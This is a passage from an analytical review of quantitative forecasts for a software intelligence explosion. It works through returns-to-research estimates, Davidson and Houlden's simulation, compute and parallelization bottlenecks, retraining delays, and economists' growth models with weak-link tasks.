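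The step from SAR to TED-AI is even further from anything METR measured. The AI Futures Model treats it as more of the same research. Tadepalli points out that people who expect superintelligence to arrive late usually dispute this step. They argue that outside factors, such as the need to collect data in fields beyond AI research, will delay it.

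## Models of a software intelligence explosion

The AI Futures Model tracks coding, experiments and research taste separately. Forethought's models combine them into one number, the returns to software research (r), and estimate it mainly from the history of AI research. Like the AI 2027 forecast, they hold the stock of chips fixed.

### Returns to research in the past

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the threshold with a toy example. One AI writes a research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the number of AIs that fit on the same chips. If every doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If every doubling needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the number of AIs in the model becomes infinite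 after eight months. If every doubling needs exactly twice as many, each takes 2 months, which corresponds to an r of 1.

The simplest estimate of r from past data is the ratio of two growth rates. For algorithms in general, the median improvement on large problems was 28% a year over several decades. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson trust this estimate least. The other estimates in the table come from a more careful analysis by Epoch AI, which for image recognition counted the people who wrote papers on both computer vision and deep learning.

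| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these fields to today's leading AI, and even there Epoch's 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The data also measure the compute needed to train an AI, while the loop depends on how many AIs a company can run and how good they are.

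Eth and Davidson then adjust for progress that efficiency data leave out. Improvements made after the initial training, such as fine-tuning, might double r, and new abilities might double it again. Their best guess for current research is therefore an r of 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the number of chips stops growing, because some past progress may have come from having more chips for experiments. They give a 30–60% chance of a software intelligence explosion under those conditions, if people do not intervene to prevent it.

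Software progress could be fast even if it fizzles. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to current yearly progress from software and chips combined.

### The starting point and the initial speed-up

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) turns this argument into a simulation. It starts when a company deploys ASARA ("AI systems for AI R&D automation"), meaning AI that can do all of the company's AI research. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AIs replace each human researcher, and that each AI is as capable as that person and thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold.

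ASARA is weaker than AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best researcher in the company instead of the average one. Davidson and Houlden consider ASARA closer to AI 2027's superhuman coder.

They estimate how much this extra labour would speed up software research in several ways:

| Method | Speed-up of software research |
|---|---|
| Asking five researchers for the total | 10 |
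| Asking them about each source of speed-up separately | 28 |
| Asking researchers how much having less computing power would slow them down | 21 |
| AI 2027's list of gains, for a superhuman coder | 5 |
| AI 2027's list of gains, for a superhuman AI researcher | 417 |
| A simple equation for research | 15 |

The equation weights labour and experiment compute equally. Thinking 30 times as fast makes research 30^0.5 = 5.5 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers adds a smaller factor of 30^0.3 = 2.8, because they duplicate one another's work. Together, the two make research 15 times as fast.

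Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median speed-up of 8, with a range of 2 to 32. They reason that weaker AI will have sped up research before ASARA arrives and found some of the easier improvements. Within the range, every doubling is equally likely, so the speed-up has the same chance of being between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32. The AI 2027 forecast used most of the same evidence, much of which is a few people's guesses about a situation none of them has experienced.

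### How r falls from 4 to 1.2

Here r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research labour, with experiment compute held fixed. Software is measured in equivalent copies of the AI. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch's estimate of r for image recognition and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
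| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the initial training | 4 |
| No growth in chips for experiments | 3 |
| No larger hardware on which to find new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Fewer easy ideas left by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment doubles r because a company with more efficient training can build a smarter AI instead of a cheaper one. Small machine learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2. In reply to a reader, Davidson later compared his assumptions with a calculation from the AI 2027 surveys. His assumptions implied that ten times the effective compute makes AI researchers four times as productive, while the surveys implied a factor of 2.2. He said he might have given too much weight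 to capability.

Without the gains in capability, r would probably be below 1. Counting only the cost of running AI, Davidson and Houlden estimate an r of 1 to 2 and conclude that acceleration is still fairly likely. But they do not apply the three reductions at the bottom of the table to this estimate, which would lower it to about 0.3 to 0.6.

Davidson and Houlden make their largest reduction to r, from 3 to 1.7, because researchers may have made easy discoveries each time larger hardware became available. OpenAI found that the efficiency of image recognition at a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months, compared with nine months in Epoch's analysis, so Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that the effect is small in AI companies' own data, because they probably measure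 algorithmic progress every few months. The reduction is still reasonable here because the image recognition data span seven to ten years.

The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, again with every doubling equally likely. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which is the basis for the paper's statement that progress will probably accelerate after the initial speed-up.

### The ceiling

Software can't improve forever on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden guess that training efficiency can rise 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond its level at ASARA before it reaches the limit, with a middle value of 11.

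Part of this distance is the gap in learning efficiency between ASARA and the human brain. By their estimate, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing up and learning a profession. If training ASARA takes 10^28 operations, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. They allow for a gap of anywhere from a factor of 100 to a factor of 1 million.

The remaining 4 to 10 orders of magnitude would come from improving on the brain. A brain has about 10^14 connections but receives only about 10^9 seconds of experience in thirty years. If it followed the same scaling rules as language models, it would be far too large for that amount of data, and a smaller one trained for longer could match it with 10 to 100,000 times less computation. Experts also spend most of their lives learning things irrelevant to their work, so skipping that learning allows a further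 gain of at least 3 to 10 times. Other items on the list, such as a better learning algorithm than the brain's, are much closer to pure guesses.

### Doublings and years of progress

Davidson and Houlden report their results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, from software and chips combined. This makes the results easier to picture, but two of the paper's figures seem to conflict. Software doubles every three months, which means it grows 16-fold a year, but effective compute, which includes both software and chips, grows only about tenfold a year.

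The figures use different units. Training efficiency doubles about twice a year, and each doubling counts as two doublings of software because it also makes AI more capable, so software doubles about four times a year. One year of overall progress is about four doublings of effective compute, two from training efficiency and roughly two from growth in computing power. That is a factor of 16, which is close enough to tenfold for a model this rough.

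With chips fixed, software has to supply all four of those doublings, which takes eight software doublings per year of progress. A ceiling 11 years of progress away is therefore 88 software doublings away. Davidson and Houlden mention a conversion of four doublings a year for the ceiling, which must refer to effective compute. If it referred to software, even the most distant ceiling would allow only eight years of overall progress, but about a fifth of the runs produce ten.

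### Running the model by hand

The simulation needs only two rules:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p · (1/r − 1))

next r = current r − (starting r / number of doublings to the ceiling)

The exponent p measures how much research speeds up when labour increases, after allowing for duplicated work and the need for experiments. Its median is 0.3. A low p makes changes in speed more gradual, whether progress is accelerating or slowing down. The second rule reduces r to zero at the ceiling, where further research achieves nothing.

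At the median values, the initial speed-up of 8 shortens the doubling time from three months to 11.4 days. With r at 1.2, the first rule multiplies it by 2^(−0.05) = 0.966, so the second doubling takes 11.0 days. Meanwhile, r falls by 1.2/88, or a little under 0.014. The next two doublings take 10.7 and 10.3 days. Continuing in this way gives the following:

| Software doublings completed | r | Length of next doubling, days | Time since ASARA, days | Years of overall progress |
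|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.09 | 9.2 | 82 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 8.6 | 152 | 2 |
| 24 | 0.87 | 9.7 | 224 | 3 |
| 32 | 0.76 | 14 | 312 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 27 | 458 | 5 |
| 48 | 0.55 | 79 | 804 | 6 |

Progress accelerates for about five months, until r drops below 1. At its fastest, software improves about 11 times as fast as before ASARA. The first year brings 4.4 years of overall progress and the second about 1.4. Counting a year of progress as exactly tenfold growth in effective compute would raise the 4.4 to 4.9, so the choice of unit makes little difference.

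The assumption about how r falls makes a much bigger difference. If r stayed at 1.2, the doublings would keep getting shorter and the equation would reach infinity after 11 months. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that r might not decline steadily, as they assume. Returns might stay high until software is within an order of magnitude of the ceiling, or collapse long before that because further progress needs enormous experiments.

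### How much progress in a year

The Monte Carlo simulation varies all four inputs. Davidson and Houlden round its results to a 60% chance of at least three years of progress within one year and a 20% chance of at least ten. They consider thirty years of progress in one year implausible without a completely new approach to AI.

The table compares the unrounded results with a simpler calculation, in which software progress speeds up by the same initial factor (2 to 32) and then stays at that speed. A sixfold speedup is enough to produce three years of overall progress in one year, because software accounted for only half of the earlier progress.

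| Outcome | Full simulation | Constant speed after the initial jump |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in a year | 56% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress in a year | 17% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress in four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop hardly changes the probabilities, because the runs that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down. The paper's best-known results therefore depend almost entirely on the estimate of the initial speed-up. The loop matters much more over shorter periods such as four months, where it doubles the chance of three years of progress and makes ten years of progress possible.

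The simulation has no milestone for superintelligence, so estimating the time from ASARA to superintelligence requires an assumption about how many years of progress separate them. In the median run above, three years of progress take seven months, and six years of progress take more than two years. Ten years of progress would take longer than human civilisation has existed, because r is almost zero by then.

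To give a sense of scale, Davidson and Houlden note that it took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and another three to get to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They guess that ASI in AI 2027 is about ten years of progress beyond ASARA. That progress takes 13 months in the AI 2027 forecast, and Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance that it happens faster.

Assuming fixed computing power makes these durations too long, especially near the end of the explosion. In reply to a reader, Davidson estimated that continued growth in computing power would make the slow final part two to three times as fast. He thought it would add much less to total progress in the first year, because software research slows fairly quickly once r is below 1.

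### A gradual start

AI will probably speed up research well before it can do all of it. In a variant of the simulation, AI initially makes software progress 10% faster, and the boost then grows steadily over five years to the full speed-up of 2 to 32 times.

Starting earlier changes two other inputs. Researchers have used up fewer ideas, so the median r rises from 1.2 to 1.7. Software is also further from its limit, at 9–19 orders of magnitude instead of 6–16. With these changes, the chance of at least three years of progress in one year rises from 56% to 59%, but the chance of at least ten years almost doubles, from 17% to 32%.

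Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to the higher r and the more distant ceiling, not to the gradual start. Davidson told a reader that the gradual start would slow progress if the other inputs stayed the same. The result mainly shows how strongly the chance of extreme progress depends on r and the ceiling. Another variant, which allows for the time needed to retrain AI, gives almost the same results as the main simulation.

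### Is the ceiling range too narrow?

Readers challenged the ceiling more than any other input. One asked why a better learning algorithm than the brain's should allow a gain of 3 to 30 times, when known physical limits would also permit 300 or three million, and thought the simulation made the forecast look far better supported than it was. Davidson agreed that this part of the estimate was "especially ungrounded". He accepted that the simulation greatly understated the uncertainty, and so should have given more probability to very dramatic explosions.

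Another reader found an arithmetic error. The highest figures for improvements on the brain add up to 14 orders of magnitude, but the paper gave the total as 12. Davidson and Houlden had then lowered the 12 to 10 because 12 seemed extreme and might count some gains twice. Davidson acknowledged the error and reran the simulation with an upper limit of 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of fifteen years of progress in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

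Davidson had thought a high ceiling unlikely, partly because Epoch had found no reliable example of training efficiency improving by much more than two orders of magnitude. The reader pointed out that such data measure how much less computing power developers need to reproduce an old result. The ceiling concerns how much more they could achieve with the same computing power, where there may be more room to improve. The reader also noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson conceded that this weakened his argument.

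His remaining defence is that r may drop below 1 long before software gets near the ceiling. This is persuasive for the typical run, in which acceleration ends about a sixth of the way there, but less so for runs that start with a high r. If r starts at 3.6, it stays above 1 until software has covered more than 70% of the distance, so a higher ceiling allows many more doublings at increasing speed. The criticism therefore has little effect on the 60% estimate but suggests the 20% estimate is too low.

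### Davidson's toy model of 2026

Davidson's newer toy model, which Lifland and colleagues cite, puts superintelligence about a year after late 2026 if a software intelligence explosion happens. That year is not measured from the arrival of ASARA or a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Lifland and colleagues infer from the model that a SAR would arrive during 2027, so the takeoff from SAR to superintelligence would have to take less than a year.

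Cotra (2026) reaches a similar figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She writes that if the recent acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

A rough calculation shows how the modest speed-ups of 2026 can lead to a timescale of about a year. It assumes that AI multiplied the speed of progress by 1.2 in May and by 1.7 in November, the two values that Lifland and colleagues used to filter their model. It also assumes that each further unit of progress raises this multiplier by the same percentage. The multiplier then grows faster and faster, while 1 divided by the multiplier falls at a constant rate, from 0.83 in May to 0.59 in November. It reaches zero about 14 months later, in January 2028, when the multiplier becomes infinite.

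Small changes to the data move this date a lot. If the multiplier in May was 1.3 instead of 1.2, the time from November rises from 14 months to more than 19. If it was 1.1, the time falls to 11 months. The calculation also in effect assumes that the explosion happens, because it has each unit of progress keep raising the multiplier by the same percentage.

Davidson thinks an explosion is far from inevitable because experiment compute could still run short. The one-year figure is therefore not his overall forecast. He does think METR's report on Anthropic strengthened the case for an explosion, partly because the extra research labour that surprised him came from only about two years of progress in the company's models. He also became slightly more confident that research effort makes AI more capable, because METR thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to faster progress in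 late 2025. Even without an explosion, he expects automated research to make AI progress much faster than today.

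## What could slow or stop the software loop

Cunningham and colleagues show that when AI improves its own software, the strength of the feedback loop is the product of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. They estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. For that, they calculate that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents came out, the gain has been about 9% per point, though it has been rising.

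Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how fast the loop could go without bottlenecks. They take returns to research (r) of 1.2 to 1.9 from historical data and assume that r stays in that range. The pace of AI progress would then increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. That might not happen if researchers run short of computing power for experiments, AI can't do some of the work, members of a huge workforce hinder one another, or each trip round the loop takes too long.

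### Experiment compute

If AI multiplies research labour a thousandfold but the number of chips stays the same, much of that labour may be spent waiting for experiments. How much it can still achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year each on researchers and experiment compute, and then the price of compute halves relative to wages. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, the company uses twice as much compute per researcher and still spends equal amounts on both. If it is 2, the company uses four times as much compute per researcher and spends twice as much on compute as on staff. If it is 0.5, compute per researcher rises by only 41%, and compute's share of the budget falls. Economists call the inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements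 when it is below 1.

The table shows the speed of research, relative to the starting speed, when AI adds labour but not chips. The figures are for a case where labour and compute have equal weight and nobody duplicates anyone else's work.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
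| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

The bottom four rows are hard to tell apart at ten times the labour, so the modest accelerations of 2026 are weak evidence about what would happen at a thousand times.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of the elasticity for AI research. They used data on staff numbers, wages, computing power and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed with relative prices. They got 2.58 with one version of their model and −0.10 with another. An elasticity can't be negative, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

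The two versions disagree because they count different things as the input. The first counts raw computing power, which became far cheaper relative to wages. Companies responded by spending a larger share of their research budgets on it, as they would if compute could replace labour. The second counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so much that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing power got cheaper. Companies were then spending a larger share on an input whose price had risen, which suggests that labour couldn't replace it.

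If the elasticity is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion is the familiar one, that λ is larger than β. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of compute eventually caps research effort, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If they did, human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

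Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This weakens the second estimate most, because it makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. Once the calculation also controls for training compute, only the staff numbers can be used to estimate substitution.

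An alternative calculation in Whitfill and Wu's appendix may be more informative than either headline figure. Adjusting the price of compute lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but this one moves the estimate below the threshold. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would cap research at about 325 times its starting speed.

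Davidson answered an earlier form of the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. Davidson replied that such estimates come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful, and AI researchers might reorganise in days instead of decades.

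He also argued that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given capability. Labour and experiments then grow together, so research effort can keep growing even if neither can replace the other. This argument fails if useful experiments have to grow in size along with the largest models. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, and algorithms kept improving anyway. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, because the number of researchers was also growing and could have made up for some of the decline in experiments.

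Davidson concluded that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would probably not hold back an explosion until its later stages. The formula supports him on the speed of progress but not on its acceleration. At 0.83, a thousand times the labour makes research ten times as fast, but a further doubling of labour adds only 14%, compared with 41% at an elasticity of 1. An r of 1.2, the median in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, would fall to about 0.5, so software would be improving very quickly but at a slowing rate, unless experiments also needed less and less compute.

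If the manufacturing figure applied, the effect on duration would be much larger, because research on the same chips could never go more than about six times as fast. Software supplied only about half of earlier AI progress, so research at that speed, with no new chips, would produce about three years of overall progress per year. The ten years of progress that Davidson and Houlden put between automated research and superintelligence would then take more than three years, even if ideas did not get harder to find. Davidson's own estimate allows for this possibility, since he gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

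### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Forethought's simulation begins when AI can do all of the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether the loop could take off earlier, while people still do part of it. His model divides AI research into tasks and separates two ways AI improves. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power.

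Tadepalli separates them because a large number of weak researchers can't always replace a strong one. In the usual models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, which seems right.

Efficiency gains alone can't sustain an explosion, because the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck, as they do in GATE. Tadepalli uses GATE's elasticity between tasks, 0.61. At that value, if AI could do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour would multiply research only about sixfold. Capability gains alone can't sustain one either, because if AI learns new tasks without getting more efficient, the same computing power has to cover more work. A company with 1,000 researchers and chips that can do the work of 1,000 more would never have more than 2,000 researchers'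 worth of labour.

An explosion therefore requires two conditions at once:

efficiency returns = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort) > 1

capability returns = (rate at which the human-only share shrinks) / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort) > 1

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When it is low, each task that humans still do slows research more, so automation has to proceed faster to compensate.

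Tadepalli estimates that research effort grows at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year, based on staff numbers at leading companies, and that efficiency grows at 0.92. The efficiency returns are therefore 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, which is barely enough. He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days from 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He also estimates, from how long research tasks take people, that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the remaining work. Software progress alone then shrinks the share of work that only humans can do at a rate of 1.16 a year. The condition requires only about 0.34, so the capability returns are about 3.45.

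He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published range of evidence:

| | Point estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and describe the past. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

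That rate is a weighted average of four estimates that disagree widely. Falling prices for running AI imply 1.17 a year, which gets half the weight. Language-model training implies 0.99, and image recognition 0.92. The fourth estimate, 0.09, covers only improvements that work equally well at any scale. Dropping it and splitting its weight between the other two training estimates would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.24. Whether the condition holds therefore depends partly on how the sources are weighted.

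The capability estimate also rests on little data. Tadepalli fits the spread of task lengths to the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while AI research includes projects that last months. With his lowest value for that spread and the other inputs unchanged, the capability returns are still about 1.4, so the condition has some room for error.

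Full automation would remove the capability condition, because no tasks would be left for humans, but it would not remove the efficiency condition, which is closer to failing. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the need for experiment compute, which could stop an explosion that his equations allow. And it treats an AI with better research taste than any person only as more efficient at choosing experiments, so it leaves out how the fastest takeoffs happen in the AI Futures Model.

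Tadepalli doesn't estimate how long an explosion would take, but with returns this close to 1 it would accelerate slowly. If we ignore duplication and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, ten doublings take about 8 months at returns of 1.07, 10 months at exactly 1 and 14 or 15 months at 0.9. Whether returns are above or below 1 eventually makes a large difference, but it makes very little over those ten doublings, which amount to a thousandfold improvement.

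### Limits to parallel research

The exponent λ in the standard equation allows for duplicated work, but every doubling of the workforce still speeds up research by the same percentage. Under this equation, a company with enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. His example is a project to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

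Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a company can use at once. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing up work and combining the results. Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. Better technology raises the ceiling, but improving it is itself research and takes time.

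After automation, the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises compared with the AI workforce. If it rises at least as fast, the usual results hold. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens, but a slower one. If it rises more slowly still, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

The margin between these outcomes may be small. Suppose r is 1.2, duplication below the ceiling is ignored, and the AI workforce doubles each time software does. Progress then accelerates only if the ceiling rises by at least about 78% per software doubling. If the first doubling of software takes a month, ten doublings take 6.3 months when the ceiling also doubles each time, 8.2 months when it rises by about 87%, and almost 16 months when it rises by about 62%. With a higher r, progress could accelerate even if the ceiling rose more slowly.

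There are practical reasons to expect some ceiling. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also need enough useful work to keep them all busy. Copies of the same AI tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins.

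AI researchers would have advantages over people, though. New copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. Thinking faster also shortens the steps that have to happen in order, which adding copies does not do. If the extra copies were useless, the initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's simple equation would fall from 15 to 5.5, which is still large.

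Nobody has measured how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and finding the point at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work. Until someone does this, his argument is a reason to be less sure of durations based on r, but it can't be used to estimate how much longer they should be. The argument mainly weakens the evidence for an explosion, because in his model an explosion no longer follows from software having improved faster than research effort grew. If software had improved more slowly, his model would ​still predict no explosion.

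### The time each cycle takes

Even perfectly coordinated researchers have to wait for a new AI before they can benefit from it. This wait is part of what Ord calls the generation time, which must shrink towards zero quickly enough for growth to reach infinity.

Suppose the first trip round the loop takes six months. If each later trip takes half as long as the one before, any number of trips can fit into a year. If instead the second trip takes half of six months, the third a third, the fourth a quarter and so on, the trips still become arbitrarily short, but their total time grows without limit. Ten trips take about a year and a half, and a thousand take nearly four years.

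Whether AI capability reaches infinity by some date depends on the number of trips around the software loop, and hardly at all on how much AI improves on each trip. Infinitely many improvements can add up to infinity even if they are small and shrinking, while a finite number of finite improvements cannot. A continuous equation can therefore mislead. In the standard equation, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at some date, but none of it does if each generation of AI takes a minimum time, because only finitely many trips then fit before any date.

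The absence of an infinite value in the equation is no reason to expect a long takeoff. If every trip around the loop took six months and squared the level of AI, the level would rise from 10 to 10^16 in four trips, or two years.

Some loops already take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the AI itself stays the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the most advanced technology for making chips would take decades. Ord finds it quite plausible that automation would reduce the time per loop to some minimum, so that growth would accelerate for a while and then settle at a very fast but steady exponential rate. Growth would later level off as AI approached whatever limit applies.

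Training new models is probably the cycle that matters most for software. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more and say there is no direct evidence on how much this would delay an intelligence explosion. Two ways around the delay are to keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and to train faster. Ord credits Eth and Davidson's work for Forethought with considering an AI that repeatedly shortens the training of its successors.

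The second approach works because a company can use better algorithms in two ways. If they are four times as efficient, it can train a model with four times the effective compute in the same three months, or double the effective compute and finish in half the time. Suppose the company wants a thousandfold increase in effective compute, and research makes algorithms four times as efficient for each new model. If every training run lasts three months, the company needs five models, which take 15 months. If it halves the training time with each model, it needs ten models, but they take just under six months in total, or about seven if no run can be shorter than a week.

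Progress can therefore still accelerate when models have to be retrained from scratch. But retraining uses up half of the efficiency gains in this example, and research has to deliver the same fourfold gain in less and less time. Davidson and Houlden's variant with retraining gave almost the same results as their main simulation, which fits this argument. The AI Futures Project found that retraining had a larger effect, making the typical takeoff slower and very fast takeoffs less common. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either way of avoiding retraining can go.

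### Limits on acceleration and limits on speed

The minimum time needed to train a new model mostly rules out takeoffs of a few weeks or months and adds little to takeoffs of several years. In the earlier example where each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, ten doublings take a little over three months, about as long as one current training run. Waiting for several new models to train could easily double or triple that. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the last, ten doublings take more than two years, and much of the training can happen while researchers work on the next improvement.

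Shortages of experiments, slow progress in efficiency, tasks that only people can do and a ceiling on parallel work can all push r below 1, and their effect grows with the distance to superintelligence. If superintelligence is only a few doublings beyond automated research, the initial speed-up may get AI there before any of these limits has much effect. If it is dozens of doublings away, they can stretch a takeoff from months to many years.

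Measuring r today can't settle which of these will happen. Ord points out that acceleration over some range, however well measured, is evidence for an explosion but not proof, because the returns may change beyond that range. A short takeoff also doesn't require acceleration. If AI kept research at ten times the speed people alone would have managed, each year would bring a decade of progress.

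## What economists' growth models say about duration

Economists' growth models mostly measure an economy's annual output of goods and services rather than the abilities of AI. They estimate growth rates and the conditions under which growth keeps accelerating. If it does, some also give the date at which income becomes infinite in the equations. The models rarely include a milestone for superintelligence, so the durations they give are between economic events, such as the time growth takes to rise from 2% to 10% a year.

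Aghion, Jones and Jones set the pattern in 2017. In their simplest equation, a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on how much capability it already has. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an equation of the same form:

dX/dt = g · X^Φ

X starts at 1 and g is its initial growth rate. If Φ (phi) is above 1, growth accelerates and X becomes infinite after

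1 / ((Φ − 1) · g) years

The initial growth rate matters as much as the strength of the feedback. If Φ is 1.2, an economy that starts out growing 3% a year would take 167 years to reach infinity. AI software that starts out tripling in efficiency every year, a continuous rate of about 110%, would take four and a half years. Economists' models can therefore give much longer durations than the software models even when they assume equally strong feedback.

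Aghion, Jones and Jones also divided production into tasks, some done by machines and some by people. In that version, growth can explode if AI takes over every task, both in making goods and in finding new ideas. If a few essential tasks still need people, they can limit overall growth.

### How a few tasks cap output

Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. How much they matter depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1 in their model. Suppose AI does some tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost, and those tasks account for a share s of today's costs. Output then grows by a factor of

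(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is finite because the other tasks are as scarce as before. The table shows the factor for three values of σ.

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, a third of the economy | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% of the economy | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

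Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 in their main results. At that value, unlimited free software would raise US output by less than 1%, and unlimited free cognitive work would raise it by 19% (the paper reports 18%). Even with 95% of the economy automated, output would not quite quadruple. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which they put at 0.5% a year.

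These figures assume that the displaced workers and equipment stay idle. If they could all move to the remaining tasks, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1−s), and free cognitive work would add 78% instead of 19%. Jones and Tonetti's full simulation includes this shift.

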